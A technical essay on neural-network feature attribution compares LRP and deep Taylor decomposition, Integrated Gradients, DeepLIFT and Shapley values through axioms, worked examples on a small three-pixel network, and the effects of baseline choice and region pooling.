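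Consistency cannot pick out a good method, since even an equal split of a positive output meets it. The principle that is meant to do the selecting is the Taylor expansion around a root point x̃, where f(x̃) = 0:

f(x) = Σ_p (∂f/∂x_p at x̃) · (x_p − x̃_p) + remainder

Each term of the sum is one pixel's score. Ideally, the root point is the same photograph with only the object removed. Montavon and colleagues imagine a photograph of a building with the building blurred and the trees and sky untouched. In practice, searching for a root point is slow and can fail. In large networks, the nearest root point often looks identical to the original image, so a person learns nothing from the difference x − x̃.

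Deep Taylor decomposition therefore makes a separate expansion at each neuron, where root points are easy to find. The z+ rule comes out as follows. Suppose that the relevance of neuron k is its value times a positive constant, R_k = c_k · a_k, and that the neuron's own constant term is zero or negative. Now dim all the inputs with positive weights by the same fraction t and leave the others alone. The weighted sum falls by t · Σ_j a_j·w⁺_jk, so it reaches zero when

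t = a_k / Σ_j a_j·w⁺_jk

An input with a positive weight has then changed by t·a_i, and the slope of the relevance with respect to it is c_k·w_ik. Multiplying the two gives its message:

R_(i←k) = c_k · w⁺_ik · t · a_i = (a_i·w⁺_ik / Σ_j a_j·w⁺_jk) · R_k

This is the z+ rule. For h₁ at the image (1, 2, 1), the value is 3 and the positive contributions sum to 4, so t is 3/4 and the root point is (1/4, 1/2, 1). Searching in other directions leads to other root points and other rules:

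| How the search moves from (1, 2, 1) | Root point of h₁ | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dims all pixels | (0, 0, 0) | 2 | 2 | −1 | LRP-0 |
| Dims only pixels with positive weights | (1/4, 1/2, 1) | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 | z+ |
| Takes the shortest route | (0, 1.5, 1.5) | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | w² |
| Heads for the least favourable values between 0 and 3 | (0.5, 1, 2) | 1 | 1 | 1 | zᴮ |

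Each row sums to 3, the value of h₁. Montavon and colleagues choose between the rules according to which inputs are possible: w² when inputs can be any real number, z+ when they cannot be negative, and zᴮ when they have a lower and an upper limit. But here all four root points are possible images, so this criterion isn't enough to choose a rule.

To continue to the next layer down, each lower neuron's relevance must again be its value times a constant. Under the z+ rule it is a_i·c_i, with

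c_i = Σ_k w⁺_ik · R_k / Σ_j a_j·w⁺_jk

c_i varies with a_i, since a_i affects both R_k and the sum in the denominator. Montavon and colleagues argue that c_i is close enough to constant, because a_i is only one of many values in these sums.

One claimed benefit over gradients is continuity. In a ReLU network that computes the larger of two pixels, Gradient×Input assigns the whole output to the brighter pixel and switches abruptly when the other becomes brighter. For the network used to show this, the z+ rule splits the output equally when the pixels are equal, and the split shifts gradually as one gets brighter. The drawback is that pixels of 4 and 2 get scores of 3 and 1, although the second pixel has no effect on the maximum.

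### The trouble with root points

Sixt and Landgraf (2022), in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, argue that this theory doesn't justify the rules. They object, among other things, to treating c_k as a constant, which matters a lot in the small network. Under the z+ rule, the output gives all its relevance to h₁, so the relevance of h₁ is 2h₁ − h₂, but deep Taylor decomposition treats it as 4/3 · h₁. If we expand the true expression, again dimming only pixels 1 and 2, the scores are about 2.9, 1.1 and 0 instead of 2, 2 and 0. This network has only two hidden neurons, so there are few other values to reduce the effect of the error.

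Another objection is that a first-order expansion of a ReLU network is exact only if the root point lies in the same linear region as the input, meaning the set of inputs around it over which the gradient doesn't change. Sixt and Landgraf prove that working layer by layer cannot enlarge this region, and they note that the rules don't ensure the root points stay inside it.

Sixt and Landgraf tested this on a network with three layers of ten neurons, random weights and no positive constants. For 1,000 random inputs, they compared the gradient at the input with the gradient at the root points. For every rule they tried, some root points lay outside the region. Some gave the same network output as the original input, so they cannot explain that output. Because the network was small and untrained, the experiment doesn't show how often this happens in a working image classifier. Sixt and Landgraf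 reply that one counterexample is enough to refute a guarantee, and that deeper networks have many more regions where root points could land.

Their main result is a dilemma about how root points depend on the input. If the root points stay fixed under small changes to the input, the whole procedure reduces to

R_p = ∂f/∂x_p · (x_p − x̃_p),

which is Gradient×Input measured from a different starting point. If they move with the input, their movement affects the slopes used in the next expansion down. In the small network, a root point with h₁ = 1 gives h₁ a relevance of 2(h₁ − 1) = 4. If that root stays fixed, the slopes of this relevance with respect to the pixels are 4, 2 and −2. If it moves as h₂/2, which also equals 1 for this image, they are 5, 1 and −3. The theory does not restrict this movement, so one can produce almost any slopes, and Sixt and Landgraf conclude that it can justify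 virtually any explanation.

A more practical problem with the z+ rule is that it can produce the same heatmap for different classes. For example, the small network could have a second class with the logit 3h₁ − 4h₂, which is 1 for the image (1, 2, 1). The z+ scores for this class are 0.5, 0.5 and 0. After the usual scaling for display, they give the same heatmap as the first class, although the LRP-0 scores are quite different at 10, −2 and −7. In deep networks, something similar happens even when many neurons have positive weights. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf showed in 2020 that the product of many non-negative matrices quickly approaches a single fixed pattern. The total still changes from class to class, but the scaling removes that difference.

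Arras and colleagues suggested this might be a problem only for extremely deep networks, because the z+ rule did well in their tests on a network that answers questions about pictures of simple objects. Sixt and Landgraf trained the same kind of network to 93.5% accuracy and compared 1,000 heatmaps. The maps hardly changed when computed for a wrong answer instead of the right one. They did change when the question changed, which this network combines with the image features before its final layers. A map could therefore highlight the correct object without showing why the network chose one answer over another.

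In practice, people address the class problem by mixing rules. Kohlbrenner and colleagues found that using the z+ rule in the convolutional layers and LRP-0 in the fully connected layers above them makes the maps depend on the class again. Sixt and Landgraf accept this, but object that the maps remain insensitive to the later convolutional layers. If the last convolutional layer has an 8 × 8 output, the layers above it can only brighten or dim the map in an 8 × 8 grid.

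When the default rules give poor results, Montavon and colleagues recommend trying a larger set of rules and keeping the ones that do best on pixel flipping. That is sensible engineering, but the justification for the rules then comes from the test rather than the Taylor expansion.

### What "principled" can mean here

Sixt and Landgraf contrast deep Taylor decomposition with Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. Four axioms determine Shapley values uniquely, but no comparable result exists for deep Taylor decomposition. Existing uniqueness results also depend on assumptions. Integrated gradients, for example, accumulates gradients along a path from a baseline to the image, and Sarpong and Commey point out that each proof of its uniqueness fixes the class of methods and the path in advance.

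The gradient is also arguably more principled than LRP because it depends only on the function a network computes, a property called implementation invariance that LRP lacks. For example, a network that computes ReLU(x₁) and one that computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₂) both return x₁ when the pixels are non-negative. For the image (1, 1), the gradient is (1, 0) in both networks. LRP's z+ rule gives (1, 0) in the first but (0.5, 0.5) in the second, so half of the credit goes to x₂ even though it has no effect on the output.

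Decomposition imposes an explicit constraint that anyone can check by adding up the scores. Montavon and colleagues plotted each image's output against the sum of its pixel scores for a network that detects certain handwritten digits. Scores from the version of deep Taylor decomposition derived above summed exactly to the output, while expanding the whole network around the nearest root point lost much of the total. Guided backpropagation can't be checked this way because its values aren't supposed to sum to any particular number. The check can reveal mistakes, such as the αβ rule's total of 21 for an image with an output of 7. It would not reveal that the z+ rule draws the same heatmap for two different classes, since both sets of scores add up correctly.

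## If several methods add up exactly, why do they disagree?

For an image with d pixels, conservation is one equation with d unknowns. We can choose d − 1 of the scores freely, and the total then determines the last one. A greyscale image of 100 × 100 pixels has 10,000 scores, so 9,999 of them can take any value.

It is just as easy to make an existing heatmap conservative. If its scores S_p have a nonzero sum, we only need to multiply them all by the same number:

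R_p = S_p · f(x) / Σ_q S_q

In the small network, the sensitivity map for the image (1, 2, 1) is 25, 1 and 9. Multiplying these values by 4/35 gives about 2.86, 0.11 and 1.03, which sum to 4. The new values are still squared derivatives multiplied by a constant, so the heatmap looks the same as before after the usual scaling for display. Requiring the sum to hold for every image doesn't prevent this, because the factor can differ from image to image. An exact total alone is therefore not evidence that a heatmap is better than a gradient map.

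Bach and colleagues warn against the absolute rule, and an example with two pixels shows the problem. For f = 3x₁ − x₂ and the image (1, 1), the output is 2 and the contributions are 3 and −1. The absolute rule gives scores of 1.5 and 0.5, so pixel 2 gets a positive score even though blacking it out would raise the output to 3. The scores (3, −1) also sum to 2 and have the right signs. When the output is negative, the absolute rule makes every pixel seem to be evidence against the object.

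Attribution methods often disagree in practice. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. The comparison included methods whose scores don't add up exactly to the network's output, but methods whose scores do can also disagree, even on three pixels.

### Three other ways to reach an exact total

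**Integrated Gradients** starts at a baseline image x′ and moves in a straight line to the actual image x. Sundararajan and colleagues define a pixel's score as its total change in brightness times the average of its derivative along the way:

R_p = (x_p − x′_p) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x_p (x′ + t(x − x′)) dt

To see why the scores satisfy completeness, let g(t) be the output after a fraction t of the journey. By the chain rule,

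g′(t) = Σ_p (x_p − x′_p) · ∂f/∂x_p.

We then integrate both sides from t = 0 to t = 1. The right-hand side becomes the sum of the scores. The left-hand side becomes g(1) − g(0) by the fundamental theorem of calculus, and this equals f(x) − f(baseline).

This also solves the saturation problem from the previous section. For f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), the derivative is 1 for x < 1 and 0 for x > 1. Its average between x = 0 and x = 2 is 1/2, so the score is 2 · 1/2 = 1, which equals the whole change in output.

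A computer approximates the integral with a sum over discrete steps. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the total within 5% of the correct value, and they advise adding steps if it is further off. The method needs derivatives to exist along almost the whole line. A function that outputs the larger of two pixels doesn't meet this requirement on the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), because the pixels are equal at every point, so Integrated Gradients can't assign scores in that case.

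**DeepLIFT** replaces derivatives with differences from a reference, as the previous section showed for a single ReLU. One first runs the baseline through the network to get a reference value for every neuron. Write Δ for the difference between a value and its reference. In a weighted sum, each input contributes its weight times its own Δ, and any constant cancels. A ReLU has only one input, so that input contributes the ReLU's entire Δ. Dividing a contribution by the input's Δ gives a multiplier m, which plays the part of a derivative. Multipliers combine from layer to layer in the same way as derivatives, so for a network with one hidden layer

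Σ_p m_(p→f) · Δx_p = Σ_k m_(k→f) · Σ_p m_(p→k) · Δx_p = Σ_k m_(k→f) · Δh_k = Δf.

The middle step holds because the contributions to each neuron k add up to its Δ. Repeating the argument extends it to deeper networks.

Shrikumar and colleagues call this treatment of the ReLU the Rescale rule. They also propose RevealCancel, which handles positive and negative contributions to the weighted sum separately. In h₁, pixels 1 and 2 add 4 to the weighted sum and pixel 3 subtracts 1. The positive contribution raises the ReLU's output by 4 if it comes first and by 3 if it comes second, which averages 3.5. The negative contribution has no effect if it comes first, because the output is already zero, and lowers the output by 1 if it comes second, which averages −0.5. The two averages sum to 3, the value of h₁.

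**Shapley values** apply the same averaging to the pixels themselves. Start from the baseline, switch the pixels to their actual values one at a time, and record how much the output changes at each step. A pixel's score is its average change over all possible orders. With a black baseline, the small network gives:

| Order of switching on | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 4 | 3 | −3 |
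| 1, 3, 2 | 4 | 2 | −2 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 5 | 2 | −3 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 5 | 2 | −3 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 3 | 2 | −1 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 5 | 0 | −1 |
| Average | 13/3 | 11/6 | −13/6 |

Each row sums to 4, because the changes in any order lead from the baseline's output to the image's output. The averages must therefore sum to 4 as well. The general formula groups the orders by which pixels come before pixel p:

R_p = Σ_S [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ f(S with p) − f(S) ]

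Here S runs over all sets of pixels that don't include p, |S| is the number of pixels in S, and f(S) is the output when only those pixels are on. The factor in the first brackets is the fraction of orders in which the pixels in S, and no others, come before p.

A 100 × 100-pixel image has 10,000! possible orders, so in practice one has to sample or approximate. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that even a single order takes 10,000 runs of the network. They also suspect that some of the half-switched images look unlike anything in the network's training data, which could distort the scores.

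All of these methods give the same total for the small network:

| Method, black baseline | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 5 | 2 | −3 |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale | 5 | 2 | −3 |
| DeepLIFT, RevealCancel | 4 | 11/6 | −11/6 |
| Shapley values | 13/3 | 11/6 | −13/6 |
| Equal split | 4/3 | 4/3 | 4/3 |

The top two rows are also the LRP-0 scores, but this agreement is not independent confirmation. Without constant terms, the same neurons stay active as a black image is brightened towards (1, 2, 1). The derivatives therefore stay constant, and Integrated Gradients, which averages them, reduces to Gradient×Input. The Rescale rule does too, because its ratio is 1 for every active ReLU and 0 for every inactive one. Constant terms usually break this equality.

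### Sharing a joint effect

For f = 3x₁ − x₂, every method in the table except the equal split gives (3, −1). These methods disagree only when the effect of one pixel depends on another. The simplest case is min(x₁, x₂), the smaller of two pixel values. For the image (1, 3) and a black baseline, the output is 1. Integrated Gradients and the Rescale rule assign all of it to pixel 1, while Shapley values and RevealCancel assign 1/2 to each pixel.

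Both answers can reasonably be justified. Pixel 2 is brighter than pixel 1 all along the path from black, so small changes to it never affect the output. But if pixel 2 stayed black, the output would be zero however bright pixel 1 became. Shrikumar and colleagues call the one-sided answer misleading because it hides that both pixels are relevant. Sundararajan and colleagues, who use the same example, find it "somewhat subjective" to prefer either result.

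People's intuitions about how to split the output also change with the example. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* considers the function x₁¹⁰⁰x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the values of two pixels. If both equal 2, Shapley values again divide the output equally, since blacking out either pixel reduces it to zero. Integrated Gradients gives 100/101 of the output to pixel 1. The paper calls the equal split naive and Integrated Gradients' split equitable.

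Shapley values and Integrated Gradients can disagree because Shapley values use only images in which each pixel is either fully on or fully off, while Integrated Gradients uses the images in between. For example, min(x₁, x₂) and x₁x₂/3 both output 1 for the image (1, 3) and 0 if either pixel is black, so their Shapley values are the same, 1/2 for each pixel. Integrated Gradients gives (1, 0) for the minimum and (1/2, 1/2) for the product.

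Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proved that only Shapley values satisfy three properties. Local accuracy is the same as completeness. Missingness gives absent features a score of zero. Consistency requires that if a feature's effect is at least as large in one model as in another, whatever other features are present, its score is at least as large too. Consistency compares the models only on images with pixels on or off, so accepting it means ignoring their behavior at intermediate brightness and giving the minimum and the product above the same scores.

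The theorem also requires a way to switch a feature off. Lundberg and Lee's own method, SHAP, uses the model's expected output given the features that are present. Another option is to replace the absent pixels with reference values. Sarpong and Commey note that averaging over such replacements agrees with SHAP's definition only when the features are statistically independent, which neighbouring pixels in a photograph are not.

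### What further axioms settle

The literature also uses several other axioms. The *null feature* axiom requires a score of zero for a pixel that never affects the output. *Symmetry* requires equal scores for two pixels if swapping their values never changes the output for any image and they have equal values in both the image being explained and the baseline. *Linearity* requires that if a network's output is a weighted sum of two other networks' outputs, its scores are the same weighted sum of their scores. *Implementation invariance*, from the previous section, requires equal scores for networks that compute the same function.

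The null feature axiom rules out the equal split. Together with completeness and linearity, it also determines the scores of every additive classifier. For example, f = 3x₁ − x₂ is the sum of two networks, 3x₁ and −x₂. The first does not depend on pixel 2, so pixel 2 gets zero and pixel 1 gets the entire change in output, which is 3 with a black baseline. Similarly, the second gives pixel 1 zero and pixel 2 a score of −1. By linearity, the scores for f are the sum of these, (3, −1). This rules out the absolute rule and the rescaled sensitivity map, the latter of which would give 1.8 and 0.2.

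Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, extended this reasoning to smooth functions that are not additive. Any method that satisfies the three axioms gives the gradient multiplied by (x − baseline), plus a remainder. If small changes to the function cause only proportionately small changes in the scores, the remainder is at most

L · d · M / 2,

where d is the number of inputs, M measures the greatest curvature of the function, and L measures how strongly the scores can react to a change in the function. They take this as a reason to think that the axioms are too restrictive and to keep only linearity.

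But the bound is weak for image classifiers because it grows with the number of pixels. A ReLU also has a sharp corner, where the curvature of any smooth approximation grows without limit as the approximation improves. Integrated Gradients and Shapley values satisfy all three axioms but differ by 2/3 for pixel 1 of the small network.

Taimeskhanov and Garreau also show that requiring completeness without a baseline leads to a contradiction. Consider a network that outputs 5 for every image. No pixel has any effect, so the null feature axiom sets every score to zero, but completeness requires the scores to sum to 5. With a baseline, the scores only have to sum to the difference between the two outputs, which is 5 − 5 = 0. LRP can avoid the contradiction by assigning the 5 to the network's constant term, but then the pixel scores don't sum to the output.

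### What the uniqueness proofs assume

Sundararajan and colleagues argued for Integrated Gradients in two steps, both of which turned out to have gaps. They first claimed that only *path methods*, which accumulate gradients along a route from the baseline to the image, satisfy completeness, linearity, the null feature axiom and implementation invariance. They then claimed that the straight line is the only route that also respects symmetry.

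For the first step, they relied on a 2004 theorem by the economist Eric Friedman about sharing the cost of a project. In his setting, extra demand never lowers the cost, and nobody pays a negative share. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method and Extensions*, pointed out that neither condition holds for neural networks, and that the claim is false without them. A route that doubles back gives a counterexample. For f = x₁x₂, the image (1, 1) and a black baseline, the route could brighten pixel 1, brighten pixel 2, darken pixel 1, darken pixel 2, and then brighten both again in the same order. Pixel 1 then scores −1 and pixel 2 scores 2. The scores sum to 1, and the method satisfies every axiom in the claim, but pixel 1 has a negative score even though brightening it never lowers the output.

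Lundstrom and colleagues repair the claim by adding an axiom, *non-decreasing positivity*, which says that no score may be negative if moving pixels from their baseline values towards their actual values can never lower the output. The remaining methods average scores over paths from the baseline to the image on which no pixel's value reverses direction. This class is still large and includes both Integrated Gradients and Shapley values.

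The second step has a gap because symmetry only restricts pixels with equal values. Lerma and Lucas showed in 2021 that a route can be straight in those cases and bend in all others. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* closes this gap by requiring the scores to stay the same when an input and its baseline are converted to different units, such as from Fahrenheit to Celsius. Integrated Gradients is then the only symmetric method that uses a single route without doubling back. But the restriction to a single route excludes Shapley values by assumption, and the paper's reason for it is that one route takes less computation.

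Another proof in the paper drops that restriction and adds *proportionality*, which requires each pixel's score to be proportional to its brightness if the output depends only on the total brightness. For example, ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 2) outputs 1 for the image (1, 2). With a black baseline, proportionality requires scores of 1/3 and 2/3, while Shapley values give each pixel 1/2 because neither can activate the neuron alone. Proportionality makes sense for investors who share a return on pooled money. The paper acknowledges that it looks less natural for machine learning, and concludes that a single best attribution method is unlikely to exist.

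### Axioms that LRP rules can break

LRP's z+ rule can violate all four axioms listed above. It violates implementation invariance in the previous section's example of two networks that both compute x₁. It also violates the null feature axiom there, because it gives pixel 2 half the credit in one of the networks even though that pixel doesn't affect the output.

The z+ rule is not linear, as we can see from the second class, whose logit is 3h₁ − 4h₂. The z+ scores are (2, 2, 0) for the original class and (0.5, 0.5, 0) for the second, so subtracting the heatmaps gives (1.5, 1.5, 0). Applying the rule directly to the difference between the logits, −h₁ + 3h₂, assigns all the relevance to h₂ and gives (0, 2, 1). Both results sum to 3, the difference between the two outputs, but the answer to "why this class and not that one?" depends on whether we subtract the heatmaps or the logits.

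The z+ rule violates symmetry for ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂) − ReLU(x₂), which equals x₁ + x₂ when the pixels are not negative. At the image (1, 1), the rule gives 2/3 to pixel 1 and 4/3 to pixel 2.

LRP-0 has none of these problems in a ReLU network without constants, because it equals Gradient×Input there. DeepLIFT's Rescale rule does depend on the implementation. Sundararajan and colleagues show this with two networks that, for non-negative pixels, are

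ReLU(x₁ − 1 − x₂) and ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − x₂).

The two networks always give the same output, which is 1 for the image (3, 1). With a black baseline, the Rescale rule gives scores of (1.5, −0.5) for the first network and (2, −1) for the second, while Integrated Gradients gives (1.5, −0.5) for both.

How serious this is depends on what one wants to explain. Sundararajan and colleagues argue that training can happen to reach different weights for the same function, and that explanations shouldn't depend on which weights it reaches. That is convincing if one wants to know how the output depends on the image. But a method that ignores how the neurons are arranged cannot fully explain how this particular network computed its output.

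### The choice of baseline

Even if everyone agreed on Integrated Gradients, they would still have to agree on a baseline. For the image (1, 2, 1) in the small network, with brightness from 0 to 3, the scores are:

| Baseline | Output at baseline | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 5 | 2 | −3 | 4 |
| Grey (1, 1, 1) | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| White (3, 3, 3) | 9 | −10 | −1 | 6 | −5 |

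Every score changes sign when the baseline changes from black to white, but none of these scores is wrong. Pixel 1 is brighter than black, which raised the output, and darker than white, which lowered it. A heatmap that shows pixel 1 in red or blue therefore means little unless its caption names the baseline.

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend choosing a baseline with an output near zero and no visible content. A near-zero output alone is not enough, because one can alter a photograph of a microscope imperceptibly until the network's score for "elephant" is zero, and a heatmap that used it as the baseline would partly reflect the altered photograph. Shrikumar and colleagues suggest asking what one wants to measure differences against. For handwritten digits, they use the black background. For DNA sequences, they use the typical frequencies of the four letters, or average the scores over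 several baselines made by shuffling the sequence.

A black baseline gives every black pixel a score of zero. Lundstrom and colleagues point out that this is a problem if the photograph shows a blackbird. They list several remedies from the literature, such as averaging the scores from a black and a white baseline or using training images as baselines. The averaged scores still add up exactly, but to a different total. With black and white baselines, the small network's scores become −2.5, 0.5 and 1.5, which sum to −0.5.

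The baseline may also matter more in some parts of a network than in others. In *LIG*, Suzuki, Hino and Murata (2026) applied Integrated Gradients separately to the two main parts of each layer in the language model BERT, then tested how well the combined scores matched those for the whole layer. The baseline for the attention part, which mixes information between words, had by far the larger effect.

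### The constant-shift experiment

Suppose we subtract 1 from every stored brightness in the small network. The image (1, 2, 1) becomes (0, 1, 0), and we add 2 and 1 to the weighted sums in h₁ and h₂ to compensate. The output is still 4 and the derivatives are still 5, 1 and −3. But Gradient×Input now gives (0, 1, 0), and so does Integrated Gradients with an all-zero baseline.

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) ran this test in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* on a network that recognises handwritten digits with 98.3% accuracy. One version received brightness values from 0 to 1. The other had the same weights but received values from −1 to 0, with adjusted constants in its first layer. Gradient maps and guided backpropagation were identical for both versions. Gradient×Input, LRP and Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline changed. Integrated Gradients with a black baseline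 did not, because black moved from 0 to −1 along with the image.

They then made the black baseline fail as well, by adding a checkerboard pattern to every image and again adjusting the constants. Finally, they drew a cat and calculated a shift that would make Gradient×Input reproduce it. They limited the shift to 0.3 in either direction so that the digit stayed visible. The cat showed up in the heatmaps from Gradient×Input, LRP and both versions of Integrated Gradients, although the network's predictions had not changed. Only PatternAttribution, which derives its root points from the statistics of the training data, was immune to all the shifts. Kindermans and colleagues conclude that many methods attribute incorrectly, and propose that a reliable method should be unaffected by changes that don't affect the network.

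*Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients* (2022) objects that the comparison was unfair because the black baseline shifted with the images and the zero baseline did not. Applying the same uniform shift to the zero baseline restored the original explanation. This happens because Integrated Gradients uses only the difference x − x′ and the derivatives along the line between the two images, and neither changes if both images shift together. Since each pixel can have its own shift, the same argument covers the checkerboard and the cat.

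On this view, the shift changed what the input was being compared with. In the small network, a stored zero means black before the shift and grey after it, and (0, 1, 0) is exactly the grey row in the table above. In the cat experiment, an all-zero image corresponds to a picture containing the cat's negative, so the difference between a digit and that picture contains a cat.

I think this defends the formula well but only partly answers the practical worry, because users must know what each stored number represents before they can choose a baseline. LRP-0 doesn't let them choose one, because it measures every contribution from zero. Kindermans and colleagues acknowledge that normalising the data to undo the shift would fix many of the methods, but they consider this far from a systematic solution because other transformations would need other fixes. They also worry about audio and language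 models, where nobody would notice the equivalent of a cat.

### LRP as an optimisation problem

In November 2026, Gibaru and Nyiri proved a different kind of uniqueness theorem, for LRP. They treat relevance as a flow along the network's connections and call a flow admissible if it conserves relevance at every neuron. To select one such flow, they look for the admissible flow whose proportions are closest to a *reference*, which assigns a number to every connection.

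Their measure of closeness is relative entropy, also known as Kullback–Leibler divergence. If a neuron divides its relevance in proportions p_i and the reference has proportions q_i, the relative entropy is

Σ_i p_i · log(p_i / q_i).

The relative entropy is zero if the proportions are equal and positive otherwise. Gibaru and Nyiri weight it by the amount of relevance passing through each neuron and add up the results. For references with negative numbers, they calculate the proportions from absolute values and also require the signs of the flow to fit the reference. They prove that exactly one admissible flow has a total relative entropy of zero, as long as the reference values entering each neuron don't sum to zero.

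Each standard LRP rule corresponds to a reference. LRP-0 uses the signed contributions a_i·w_ik, and the z+ rule uses only their positive parts. The αβ rule divides the positive and negative contributions by their respective totals and weights them by α and −β.

For example, the neuron h₁ has positive contributions of 2, 2 and 0, and under the z+ rule it has a relevance of 4 to pass on. Sending (2, 2, 0) to the pixels matches the reference proportions, so the relative entropy is zero. Sending (3, 1, 0) also conserves the total, but its weighted relative entropy is about 0.52. If we use the signed contributions as the reference instead, the solution for the whole network is the LRP-0 map, (5, 2, −3).

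The theorem puts the rules in a common framework and makes the choice behind each of them explicit. It does less to justify them, because the minimum is always zero. Starting at the output, one can match the reference proportions at every neuron in turn without violating conservation. The optimal flow therefore divides relevance in the reference proportions, which is how LRP originally defined its rules. Gibaru and Nyiri acknowledge that the theorem "does not select a canonical reference" and does not guarantee that the resulting heatmap is faithful to the network.

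How to measure closeness is also a choice. Gibaru and Nyiri also consider comparing the flow with the reference on each connection, using the actual amounts instead of each neuron's proportions. The closest admissible flow then generally differs from the one the standard rules give, and finding it takes an iterative calculation. They call this method Sinkhorn Relevance Propagation. It also conserves the total, but it gives another heatmap for the same output.

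## What can be learned by adding the scores over a region?

People rarely want to know about a single pixel in a photograph. They are more likely to ask how much of the "cat" output came from the cat and how much from the sofa behind it. For any set of pixels A, we can define the region total as

R(A) = Σ_(p in A) R_p.

If two regions A and B share no pixels, their combined total is R(A) + R(B), because the combined sum contains each score exactly once. (If they overlap, we have to subtract the total of the overlap, which would otherwise count twice.) If we cut the whole image into regions A₁, …, A_m without gaps or overlaps, conservation gives

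R(A₁) + … + R(A_m) = f(x).

In the small network, LRP-0 gives the three pixels of the image (1, 2, 1) scores of 5, 2 and −3. The scores of pixels 1 and 2 add up to 7, and adding pixel 3's −3 gives the output, 4.

For any list of numbers, the sums over separate regions add up to the sum over the combined region. Conservation makes the total over all pixels equal the network's output, so each region's sum can be compared with that output. Montavon and colleagues note that one can also pool a sensitivity map, but not a map from deconvolution or guided backpropagation. In the small network, the squared derivatives are 25, 1 and 9, so pixels 1 and 2 have 26/35 of the total, but this total is the squared length of the gradient, not the output.

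As with single pixels, conservation doesn't restrict the total of any one region, because the rest of the image can make up the difference.

### Pooling within an image and across a dataset

A pie chart or histogram can show the totals when there are only a few regions. The totals also make it easy to follow how an explanation changes as the image changes. Montavon and colleagues moved a handwritten 2 from left to right across a network's input and tracked the totals of the four quadrants. The network's output changed fairly little, but the quadrant totals from sensitivity analysis and from a Taylor expansion of the whole network varied strongly. The totals from deep Taylor decomposition changed reasonably smoothly.

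One can also add scores over many images. If each image's scores sum to its output, the scores of a whole dataset sum to the total of its outputs. The images (1, 2, 1), (2, 4, 2) and (0, 3, 1) have outputs of 4, 8 and 0 in the small network. Adding their LRP-0 scores pixel by pixel gives 15, 9 and −12, which sum to 12, the total of the three outputs.

The second image is just the first at twice the brightness, but it counts twice as much in these totals. Dividing each image's scores by its output would give the images equal weight, but this is impossible for the third image, whose output is zero. Pooling by position also makes sense only if the same position tends to show the same kind of thing across images. Photographs are usually better pooled by content, such as "object" and "background", which requires someone to mark where the object is.

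### From patches to pixels

In bag-of-words models, a patch is the smallest unit that gets its own score, so pixel scores are calculated from region scores instead of the other way around. Bach and colleagues divide the relevance of each vocabulary entry among the patches in proportion to how strongly each patch matched it. If no patch matched an entry, all patches share its relevance equally. The patch scores sum exactly to the output if the classifier's score is a sum with one term per vocabulary entry. For other classifiers, they use a Taylor approximation to score the vocabulary entries, so the sum is approximate.

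The last step divides the score R_l of each patch l equally among the pixels it covers:

R_q = Σ_(l covering q) R_l / |area(l)|

Here |area(l)| is the number of pixels in patch l. Each patch's score R_l is divided equally among its pixels, with R_l / |area(l)| going to each, so the pixel scores have the same sum as the patch scores.

Suppose two patches of four pixels each overlap in two pixels and have scores of 8 and −4. The two pixels that only the first patch covers get 2 each, the two shared pixels get 2 − 1 = 1 each, and the remaining two get −1 each. The sum is 4, as it should be. But the total over the area of the first patch is 6, not 8, because the second patch also affects two of its pixels. In general, the total of a region A is

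R(A) = Σ_l R_l · |A ∩ area(l)| / |area(l)|,

so each patch contributes in proportion to how much of it lies inside A. Bach and colleagues choose the equal split because they assume nothing about the structure within a patch. This has a cost at the edge of an object. If a patch lies half on a sheep and half on grass, half of its score goes to the grass, even if the patch scored highly only because of the wool.

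### Inside and outside the bounding box

Lapuschkin, Binder and colleagues (2016), in *Analyzing Classifiers*, used region totals to measure how much classifiers rely on context. They compared two models on the test photographs of PASCAL VOC 2007, a dataset with 20 kinds of objects and a bounding box around each object. One was a Fisher vector classifier, a relative of the bag-of-words model that records how an image's patches deviate from typical ones. The other was CaffeNet, a neural network they fine-tuned on photographs from the 2012 edition. They didn't crop its training images to the bounding boxes, because they wanted to see how much context it would use by itself.

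Their measure is the average relevance of a pixel outside the box divided by the average inside:

μ = (R(outside) / number of pixels outside) / (R(inside) / number of pixels inside)

A value of 1 means that pixels outside the box get as much relevance on average as pixels inside it. The table shows the ratio and the average precision for some of the classes. Average precision measures, on a scale from 0 to 100, how well a model ranks photographs that contain the object above those that don't.

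| Class | Ratio, Fisher vectors | Ratio, network | Precision, Fisher vectors | Precision, network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boat | 1.08 | 0.28 | 71 | 77 |
| Aeroplane | 0.70 | 0.09 | 79 | 88 |
| Horse | 0.40 | 0.28 | 80 | 82 |
| Sheep | 0.25 | 0.13 | 50 | 74 |
| Car | 0.17 | 0.21 | 81 | 86 |
| Chair | 0.55 | 0.68 | 52 | 51 |
| Mean of all 20 | 0.43 | 0.30 | 60 | 72 |

Lapuschkin and colleagues conclude that the Fisher model generally uses more context than the neural network. The averages support this, but much of the difference comes from a few classes, such as boats, aeroplanes and birds. The network has the higher ratio in 8 of the 20 classes, including chairs and sofas. Their claim that neural networks ignore context therefore seems too strong.

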